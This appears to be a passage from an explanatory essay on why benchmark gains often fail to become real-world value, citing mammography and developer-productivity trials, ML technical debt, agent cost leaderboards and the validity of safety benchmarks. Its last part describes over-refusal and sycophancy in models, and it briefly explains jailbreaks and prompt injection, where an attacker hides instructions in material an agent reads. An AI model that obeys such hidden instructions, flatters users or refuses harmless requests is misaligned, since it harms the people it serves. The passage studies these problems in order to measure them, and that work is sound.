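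Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) reported more encouraging results in *The Lancet Digital Health* from a later study of 7,940 patients at nine clinics in Thailand. The program detected 91% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 85% for the specialists who reviewed the same photographs, and gave about as many false alarms. Its laboratory accuracy therefore carried over to photographs it could read. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to screening with or without the program, so the study couldn't show whether the program saved anyone's sight.

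### Mammography in Sweden

The MASAI trial measured much more of what patients care about. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

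Early results showed that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, while radiologists found more cancers. Finding more cancers is still only a proxy for benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These tend to be more dangerous, and screening exists largely to prevent them. Gommers and colleagues reported this outcome in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after two years of follow-up.

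| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. By that standard, radiologists can do much less reading without increasing the number of dangerous cancers they miss, but the trial doesn't show whether they miss fewer.

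The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening might have caught some of the other 65, and early treatment could still help those women. Others may never have needed treatment, but they raise the sensitivity figure too. Only longer follow-up can distinguish the two groups.

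MASAI's gain held up at the steps where the other medical systems failed. The mammograms came from the screening programme that would use the software, so there was little distribution shift. The users were specialists who had to interpret a score and some marks on an image rather than a conversation. Reducing the number of readings was also useful even if the software was no better a judge than a radiologist. A health service would still have to weigh the software's price against the radiologists' time it saves.

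### Programmers with and without AI

Software developers are harder to study than radiologists because there is no agreed measure of their output. METR's 2025 trial measured how long developers took to complete tasks. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each expected to take about two hours, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

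Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

These models were scoring well on SWE-bench at the time. Part of the gain was lost because passing a benchmark's tests is easier than writing code that the project's own maintainers will keep. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. More was lost because the developers knew their projects so well that they could often make a change faster than they could explain it to the AI, and much of what they knew was not written down.

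METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster, and that interval also included zero.

METR doesn't trust these figures, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the others. If the developer withholds the five that AI would speed up, the trial will measure no benefit. Other developers declined to join, and participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how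 long any one task had taken. METR decided to change the design because AI had become useful enough that a fair trial of working without it was hard to run.

### More code and slightly more software

Larger studies measure output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

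These results are more encouraging than those of METR's first trial, but both measures are imperfect. A stable revert rate suggests that the additional code wasn't obviously broken, but developers rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain. Developers under orders to produce more can also raise the count by splitting one change into two. More code was accepted, but that doesn't show whether the firm's customers got better software.

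Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Most of the increase disappeared before release, and more of it between release and use.

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the work per release falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, and the same team can release 30% more. The 36% is invented to fit, but the calculation shows that a real and very large gain on one task can raise final output only modestly. Even instant coding would increase releases by only 56%.

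People have only so much use for new software, which also limits downloads. Some of the additional releases may be small improvements to programs people already have, which could help current users without attracting new ones.

### What random assignment adds

An observational study can't easily separate a tool's effect from the habits of the people who choose to use it. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women through breast screening in which radiologists could decide, for each examination, whether to use AI support. The radiologists found 17.6% more cancers when they used it. But if they turned to the AI more often when a scan already looked suspicious, the AI group would contain more cancers even if the AI had no effect. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, and their result agrees with that of MASAI, a Swedish trial that didn't need the adjustment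 because it assigned women to AI-supported screening without regard to their scans.

METR's first trial shows how badly people can judge AI's effect on their work without a measured comparison. Each developer worked both with and without AI, yet on average they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A company that had surveyed them would have concluded that AI was saving a fifth of their time.

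Randomisation protects a result only if the analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose a clinic offers a chatbot to 1,000 patients, 200 use it, and it helps 20 of them. The chatbot helped 10% of its users but only 2% of the patients who were offered it, and a clinic deciding whether to buy it needs the 2% figure. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) analyses only participants who had at least one real conversation about their health with their assigned agent. This is a reasonable way to compare how well agents help the people who use them, but it can't measure adoption because it leaves out the patients who never tried their agent.

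Trial results for AI also go out of date quickly. The developers in METR's first study worked from February to June 2025, and by February 2026 METR believed developers were probably getting a much larger benefit than it had measured. The Oxford trial's models were nearly two years old when the results appeared. MASAI's findings may last longer because a hospital can keep using the tested version of the software on the same kind of image.

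Researchers can get faster results by choosing an earlier outcome, such as clicks instead of subscriptions, pull requests instead of releases, or cancers found instead of cancers missed. Each of these earlier outcomes rose more than the later one in at least one of these studies. Interval cancers appear in the two years after a screening, so counting them takes two years, and adding participants would not have shortened the wait.

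## What a small gain in score costs to build and run

A trial can show that a better model helps its users without showing that the benefit justifies the computing it needs and the work of fitting it into a larger system and keeping it accurate for years. The engineering work was one reason Netflix did not deploy its prize-winning ensemble.

### Technical debt

Technical debt is the future work that a software team creates for itself by taking a shortcut now. Ward Cunningham first compared this to borrowing in 1992. Like a loan, a shortcut can be sensible, but it makes later changes slower and leads to more repairs. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to argue that machine learning systems are especially prone to technical debt, because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary programs plus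 others that come from their dependence on data.

A programmer can often rewrite one part of an ordinary program without touching the rest, but a trained model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one affects how the model should weigh the others. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, postcode and age. If the city redraws its postcodes, the best weights for floor area and age change too. Engineers at Google call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies to a model's settings and to how engineers choose its training data.

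Models also take inputs from other systems, whose owners may change those inputs without warning. Even correcting an error can make a model's predictions worse. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, a model trained on its readings learns to allow for the error. When someone repairs the thermometer, the predictions go wrong although nobody has changed the model. A team can protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of each input, but then it has to maintain the copies, and they become outdated.

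An input that adds almost nothing to accuracy can still cause a model to fail later. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a shop that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new numbers in its model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products that still depended on them. Researchers are tempted to add such inputs because each one raises the score slightly.

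Much of the remaining work lies outside the model. Engineers write "glue code" to get data into and out of a general-purpose machine learning package, and this can make up 95% of the code in a mature system. Glue code also ties the system to that package, so trying an alternative takes much more work. Abandoned experiments left in the code are another hazard. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

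Because the world changes, engineers have to monitor a model and retrain it. If a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0.8, that threshold may need to change after retraining. Engineers can check that the share of messages the model labels as spam matches the true share, but a useless model that guessed at the right rate would pass too. The true answers may also arrive late. The Morning Paper notes that when Booking.com predicts at booking whether a guest will leave a review, it can't check the prediction until after the trip.

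Sculley and colleagues conclude that a tiny gain in accuracy rarely justifies a massive increase in complexity. This is the judgement of experienced engineers, and the only cost figure they give for such problems is Knight Capital's loss. They concede that nobody has a strict measure of technical debt, and that a team can move quickly for some time before the debt's full effects become apparent.

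### Why an ensemble multiplies the work

Each model in an ensemble may need its own inputs, glue code, monitoring and retraining. Suppose each model relies on a separate data source that changes without warning, on average once every thousand days. A team running two models would face such a change about every 500 days, and a team running a hundred would face one about every ten days. Models that share their data would need less upkeep, but a single bad input could disrupt all of them at once.

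The models also depend on one another. Ensembles work well because their members make different mistakes, so improving one member can make the whole worse. For a simple average of two models whose errors average zero, the variance of the combined error is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the two models' errors, and ρ is the correlation between them. If both models have a typical error of 1 and the correlation is 0.2, their average has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77. Suppose an engineer then cuts the first model's error to 0.9, but the new version makes mistakes more like the second model's, raising the correlation to 0.7. The average's error rises to 0.88, and reweighting the blend lowers it only to 0.87. The engineer would have to retest the whole ensemble to discover that improving one model by 10% had made the system worse.

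### When a more accurate model is too slow

Users also have to wait for a model's prediction. Booking.com measured the effect of waiting by slowing its website for some visitors. According to The Morning Paper, an increase of about 30% in latency, the time a visitor waits for a response, cut the conversion rate by about 0.5%.

Suppose a new ranking model would raise bookings by 0.3% if it were as fast as the old one, but it makes the site 30% slower. By Booking.com's figure, that delay would reduce bookings by 0.5%, so switching to the more accurate model would lower bookings by about 0.2%. If the loss is proportional to the delay, the model would have to add less than 18% to the waiting time to increase bookings overall. An offline test would miss this because it uses records of past visits, which the new model's delay can't affect.

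An ensemble can be slow even when its members usually aren't. If each of a hundred models responds late to 1% of requests, independently of the others, a system that waits for all of them will be late 63% of the time.

Booking.com can measure the effect of the delay a model adds separately from the value of its predictions by randomly assigning visitors to three groups. The first group gets the page without the model. For the second, the model runs but the page hides its output, so these visitors get any delay without the benefit. The third group gets any delay and the predictions. The difference between the first and second groups measures the effect of the delay, and the difference between the second and third measures the value of the predictions.

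The company also avoids delay by preferring models with fewer parameters, computing some predictions in advance and storing others for reuse. InfoQ (2026) reports that in 2024 the company's platform ran more than 480 models and made 400 billion predictions a day, or about 4.6 million a second, with a latency below 20 milliseconds.

### Finding the break-even gain

An invented example shows how these costs combine. A company receives 5 million emails a year, and a program sends each one to a department. Every email that goes to the wrong department costs $2 in staff time. A new model is one percentage point more accurate, so it correctly directs 50,000 more emails a year and saves $100,000. It has the following extra costs:

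- Building it costs $150,000, which the company spreads over three years at $50,000 a year.
- Maintenance takes $60,000 a year of an engineer's time.
- Computing costs an extra 0.4 cents per email, or $20,000 a year.
- Staff check one email in 200 at $1 each, which comes to 0.5 cents per email, or $25,000 a year.

The total is $155,000, so the company would lose $55,000 a year by using the more accurate model. The smallest gain worth having is

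break-even gain = (F + N(c + h)) / (vN)

where F is the yearly cost of building and maintenance, N is the number of emails, c and h are the computing and checking costs per email, and v is the value of one more correct answer. Here it is 155,000 / (2 × 5,000,000), or 1.55 percentage points.

The table covers different computing prices and numbers of emails. It also includes a "heavy" model, which has the same accuracy and the same other costs but needs an extra 5 cents of computing per email.

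| Situation (all figures invented) | Yearly cost | Break-even gain | Result of a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million emails | $155,000 | 1.55 points | −$55,000 |
| Computing 80% cheaper | $139,000 | 1.39 points | −$39,000 |
| 20 million emails | $290,000 | 0.73 points | +$110,000 |
| Heavy model, 5 million emails | $385,000 | 3.85 points | −$285,000 |
| Heavy model, computing 80% cheaper | $185,000 | 1.85 points | −$85,000 |
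| Heavy model, 20 million emails | $1,210,000 | 3.03 points | −$810,000 |

Cheaper computing hardly helps the first model, because most of its cost is people's time. More emails help a great deal, because the company pays for building and maintenance only once. More emails make the heavy model's loss bigger, because its one-point gain is worth 2 cents per email but costs 5.5 cents.

This calculation has to use the gain achieved in actual use. If only half of a one-point leaderboard lead carried over to the company's own mail, the $110,000 profit at 20 million emails would become a $90,000 loss.

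### What accuracy costs for AI agents

Developers can often raise an AI agent's score by paying for more attempts at each task. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost nothing to over 15% with a thousand attempts per problem and over 30% with a million.

"AI Agents That Matter" compared three elaborate agents with simple baselines on HumanEval's programming problems. One baseline asked the same model up to five times, with more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The papers that introduced those agents had not reported cost prominently or compared them with such baselines, so readers could easily credit planning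 for gains that retrying might have produced.

Spending more at the start can also make an agent cheaper to run. On HotPotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to find shorter prompts that kept accuracy about the same. The cost per run fell by 53% with one model and 41% with another. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks, which a busy service might handle in an hour.

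Kapoor's group then built a public leaderboard that plots accuracy against cost, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The group ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000 in total. An agent is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other agent offers better accuracy for the same money or less. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On a test of using websites, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, and their accuracies differed by two points. Allowing a model more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

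Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a more expensive agent is better. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) analysed data from this leaderboard and found that in 27 of 35 steps up the frontier, from one agent to a costlier and higher-scoring one, the gain in score was too small to be statistically clear. On a set of 48 software tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78. The cheapest agent whose score was not clearly different cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points less, a difference of seven tasks. The leading agent may still be better, but a firm would have to try both on more of its own work to learn whether it is worth five times the price.

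Cost-of-pass combines price and accuracy. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) defines it as the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, and cites a team that cut it from $0.398 to $0.285 on a test for general-purpose assistants while keeping 96.7% of a leading agent's performance.

Cost per success can mislead if it leaves out the time people spend checking every attempt, as reviewers of AI-written code do. Suppose one agent costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. The first agent costs $0.20 per success and the second $0.56. If checking each attempt takes $5 of a person's working time, those figures rise to $10.20 and $6.11, and the second agent becomes the cheaper one.

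Reliability can also change which model is the best value. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at about $0.13. But when it divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks the model solved all 20 times, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. A company that automates refunds would care more about the second ranking, because it needs the same task to succeed every time.

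None of these figures includes the harm that failures do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. *FDE-Gym* (2026) scores an agent by how much its work improves a business metric, minus a penalty for contacting the client's staff. Models that solve up to 90% of tasks on other benchmarks score between 0.19 and 0.56 on it, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

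### When a firm's tasks differ from the benchmark's

A benchmark average can misstate a model's value even if every score behind it is right, because a firm may use the model mostly for tasks it does badly. Gans (2026) uses a bridge as an analogy in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly. Between them it has to guess from the nearest ones, so its guesses are more likely to be wrong where the spans are longer.

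Half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's model, the average error grows in proportion to the length of a gap, which gives

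error in use = benchmark error × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the error in use is 1.36 times the benchmark's. If the pylons stand at random places, CV is 1 and the error doubles. A firm that adopted such a model as soon as the benchmark suggested it would break even would lose money. Doubling the number of pylons could shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

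The formula assumes that the benchmark counts every gap once and that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. A firm whose staff ask mainly about well-covered subjects would do better than the benchmark suggests. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a revised version of the paper, states more generally that losses in use exceed the benchmark's exactly when the system is worst at the tasks an organisation uses it for most. The factor of two comes from assuming random gaps and isn't an estimate for any real language model.

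Gans advises asking for a score on each kind of task and weighting those scores by one's own workload. For example, a benchmark might be half summarising reports and half finding figures in contracts, while contracts make up 80% of a law firm's work.

| | Summaries | Contracts | Benchmark average | Law firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 80% | 71% |
| Model B | 80% | 76% | 78% | 76.8% |

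Model A leads the benchmark by two points, but Model B is almost six points better for the law firm. Model A would be the better choice only if summaries made up more than 42% of the work. Even for a firm with an equal mix of tasks, Model B would be better if a contract error cost more than about 1.4 times as much as a summary error.

If the firm can tell the tasks apart, it can use Model A for summaries and Model B for contracts and get 79.8% right. This is worthwhile if running two models doesn't cost more than the extra three points are worth. The firm could also have people check the risky answers. Gans finds that checking is most valuable when a model is almost good enough to use unchecked, because a firm wouldn't use a very bad model at all and a very good one makes few errors to catch.

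### Cheaper and simpler versions of a winner

A method that costs too much today may soon be affordable. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that costs $0.62 per puzzle on the first version of the ARC benchmark. A 2024 system with similar or lower accuracy cost about $29 per puzzle, though the two were tested under slightly different conditions. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model became 80% cheaper after its release. Price drops like these can make a method affordable if its main cost is computing, but they help much less if it needs a team of engineers to maintain it.

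Engineers can sometimes keep most of an ensemble's accuracy through distillation, in which they train one small model to imitate the outputs of a larger model or an ensemble. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tried this on speech recognition at Google in 2015, and a single distilled network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from an ensemble of ten. Distillation removes the need to run many models for every user, but someone still has to build the ensemble, and may have to rebuild it whenever the data change.

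A small model can also win through specialised training. *Mint-Agent* (2026) reports that its finance model scored 60.5% on a test of financial analysis, 3.7 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost $0.21 per question, compared with $0.96 for Sol. Those prices exclude the cost of training the finance model, which a firm with few questions might never earn back.

Contests also produce knowledge that other people can use. Amatriain lists several lessons from the Netflix Prize besides the two methods that Netflix deployed. Contestants found that people's tastes change over time in ways a model should track, and they extended matrix factorization to learn from what people do as well as from the ratings they give. Whether a sponsor deploys the winning code is therefore a poor measure of the contest's value to the field.

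### When not deploying is the right decision

The email company with 5 million messages would be right to reject the new model because the gain was worth less than it cost. The benchmark score may still have been accurate, held up on new data and measured what the company wanted. The problem would lie with the benchmark if the lead had come from contamination, or if sending emails to the right department didn't save any staff time.

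The decision applies to one company at one time. Another company with 20 million emails should use the same model, and the first should repeat the calculation if its email volume grows or maintenance becomes cheaper. Even a small gain can justify a new model. If the new model cost no more per email to run and check than the old one, a gain of a tenth of a point on a billion emails a year would be worth $2 million annually, far more than the $110,000 a year for building and maintenance.

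## What safety benchmarks measure

The email company knew how much work a wrong answer caused, because its staff had to redirect each misdirected message. A developer who runs a safety benchmark seldom has a comparable count of the harm a model does and has to use the score instead. This makes it especially hard to check whether the score tracks the outcome people want.

### What the tests ask a model to do

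Many safety benchmarks send a language model requests it should turn down, such as for help with fraud, and count how many it refuses. Some add a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply anyway. Over-refusal benchmarks send harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many the model answers. Other tests use multiple-choice questions about ethics, stereotypes or popular misconceptions.

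Agents need different tests because they can act as well as talk. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four such tests. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify which records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes when told to carry it out. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email.

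A model can do well on one safety benchmark and badly on another because they test different behaviour. Wang and colleagues had results for 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm but second to last on InjecAgent. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. The benchmarks may all be sound, but a developer can't use one score in place of another.

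### Construct validity

The "construct" in construct validity is the property a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or honesty. Comparing a test with other tests can provide two kinds of evidence that it measures its construct.

Suppose a school gives its pupils two reading tests and an arithmetic test. If both reading tests measure reading, pupils who do well on one should do well on the other. This agreement is called convergent evidence. The reading tests should also agree with each other more than either agrees with the arithmetic test, which is called discriminant evidence. If all three agree equally well, they may be measuring something more general, such as how well pupils cope with exams. In the same way, two refusal benchmarks should rank AI models similarly, and that ranking should differ from the models' ranking on a mathematics benchmark.

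Few benchmark designers collect such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but only about 41% had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the terms whose definition is contested. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

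These percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general, and only about 8% of the sample concerned alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### How "always unsafe" beat five models

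A scoring rule can undermine a test even when the questions are good. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything, and a share p of the records really are unsafe. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdict is right whenever the record happens to be unsafe, so its precision is p. Therefore

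F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

If half the records are unsafe, the program scores 1/1.5, or 0.667. In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results. Those models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. On a test where 90% of the records were unsafe, the program would score 0.947.

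F1 does not directly count harmless records that a model correctly clears. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, yet its F1 was 0.702, barely above that of a program that flags every record without reading it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, was 76%, compared with 50% for the program. Statisticians already knew about this weakness of F1, but it matters here because a developer who chose a monitoring model by F1 could end up with one that flags nearly everything.

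A refusal benchmark has a similar weakness, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. An over-refusal benchmark would expose that model. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal, so a developer needs to see both scores.

### The same answers under five scorers

Most refusal benchmarks use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the judge and its instructions matter. They separated the prompts from the scorer in five benchmarks whose harm categories all came from AI companies' usage policies. They then collected answers from 13 open models to every set of prompts and applied every scorer to all the answers.

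The table gives the results for one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions. Every scorer judged the same answers.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Share of answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | Near 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
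| HEx-PHI | An answer that clearly complies against policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | An answer with specific harmful details | About 12% |

A company could report that its model gave unsafe answers 12% or 97% of the time for the same model and questions. Across the experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 points (one standard deviation), compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. But the scorer mattered more than the prompts for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

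A strict scorer that lowered every model's score equally would not change the ranking. Rankings were fairly consistent at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. But in the middle, a model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. Buyers are most likely to need a benchmark for models in the middle, because they can easily recognise the extremes without one.

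Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy it was only 0.29. A model's privacy ranking was a better predictor of its ranking for other harms on the same benchmark, where the correlation was 0.69. Many of the disputed answers explained something sensitive, such as how surveillance cameras can expose private information, without giving instructions. Some scorers flagged any such explanation, while others flagged only steps that someone could follow.

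Desai and colleagues found a related effect in a much larger set of benchmarks. Model rankings on a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to rankings on other multiple-choice tests than to rankings on refusal tests with written answers. In their analysis, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The size of that effect is uncertain because most of the tests that used an AI judge were also refusal tests, which makes format and subject hard to separate.

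Developers have no common standard for these choices. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to leading models.

### One score for several behaviours

HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford University, averages results from five datasets into one safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests that could explain models' results on the four datasets that might measure it. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94% of the items on average, so the results barely distinguished one model from another. Only the HarmBench scores, which averaged 67%, varied enough to analyse.

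Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a simple version, the chance that a model with refusal ability θ passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If performance on the whole test depends on a single ability, one θ per model should predict that model's results well. Otherwise, predicting them takes several θ values per model.

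The researchers had results from 81 models on 398 items, which include direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. A formula that gave each model a separate ability for each type of item predicted the hidden results better than the best formula with a single ability per model. The geometric mean probability assigned to the actual results rose from about 72% to 77%.

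Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Reproducing a novel depends largely on whether the model memorized it, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, assuming two abilities instead of one raised the same average only from about 75% to 76%. The improvement appeared in every repetition, but without those items, HarmBench comes much closer to measuring one thing.

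Because the benchmark mixes copyright items with dangerous requests, two models can have the same overall score but perform very differently on dangerous requests. Suppose two models each pass 280 of the 398 items, for a score of 70%. One passes all 100 copyright items and 180 of the 298 dangerous requests (60%). The other passes 20 copyright items and 260 dangerous requests (87%).

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. On 13 items, the two companies' models passed at clearly different rates even when their overall refusal ability was the same. When the researchers matched models on each type of item separately, only one item still showed a clear difference. This method could still miss differences between the companies' models, because it estimates ability from the same items it is checking. The results also depend on HELM Safety's two AI judges, and the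 researchers counted an item as passed only when both gave it a perfect mark.

### Safety tests that follow general capability

In 2024, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and several universities asked whether a larger, more capable model would score better on safety tests without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built a general capability score for 26 chat models:

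1. Score every model on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differ most.
4. Use that weighted sum as each model's capability score.

With only two benchmarks whose scores tended to rise and fall together, the method would give each a weight of about 0.71. A model that was 1 standard deviation above average on one and 0.6 above on the other would get 0.71 × (1 + 0.6), or about 1.1. For the 12 real benchmarks, a single number calculated this way accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores.

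Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety test. This compares only how the models rank, so it is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low.

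| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
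| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. A company could do this by training a larger model and announcing its higher TruthfulQA score. Capability can also make some problems worse. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models tended to flatter users more and to know more about weapons.

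ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. The two can differ, just as a con artist can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement, because plausible arguments about what a test measures often turned out to be wrong.

A safety metric can also absorb capability through its formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One measure of this is the Brier score, in which lower is better. In its simplest form, it averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is the sum of two parts:

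Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty that remains because the model is often wrong

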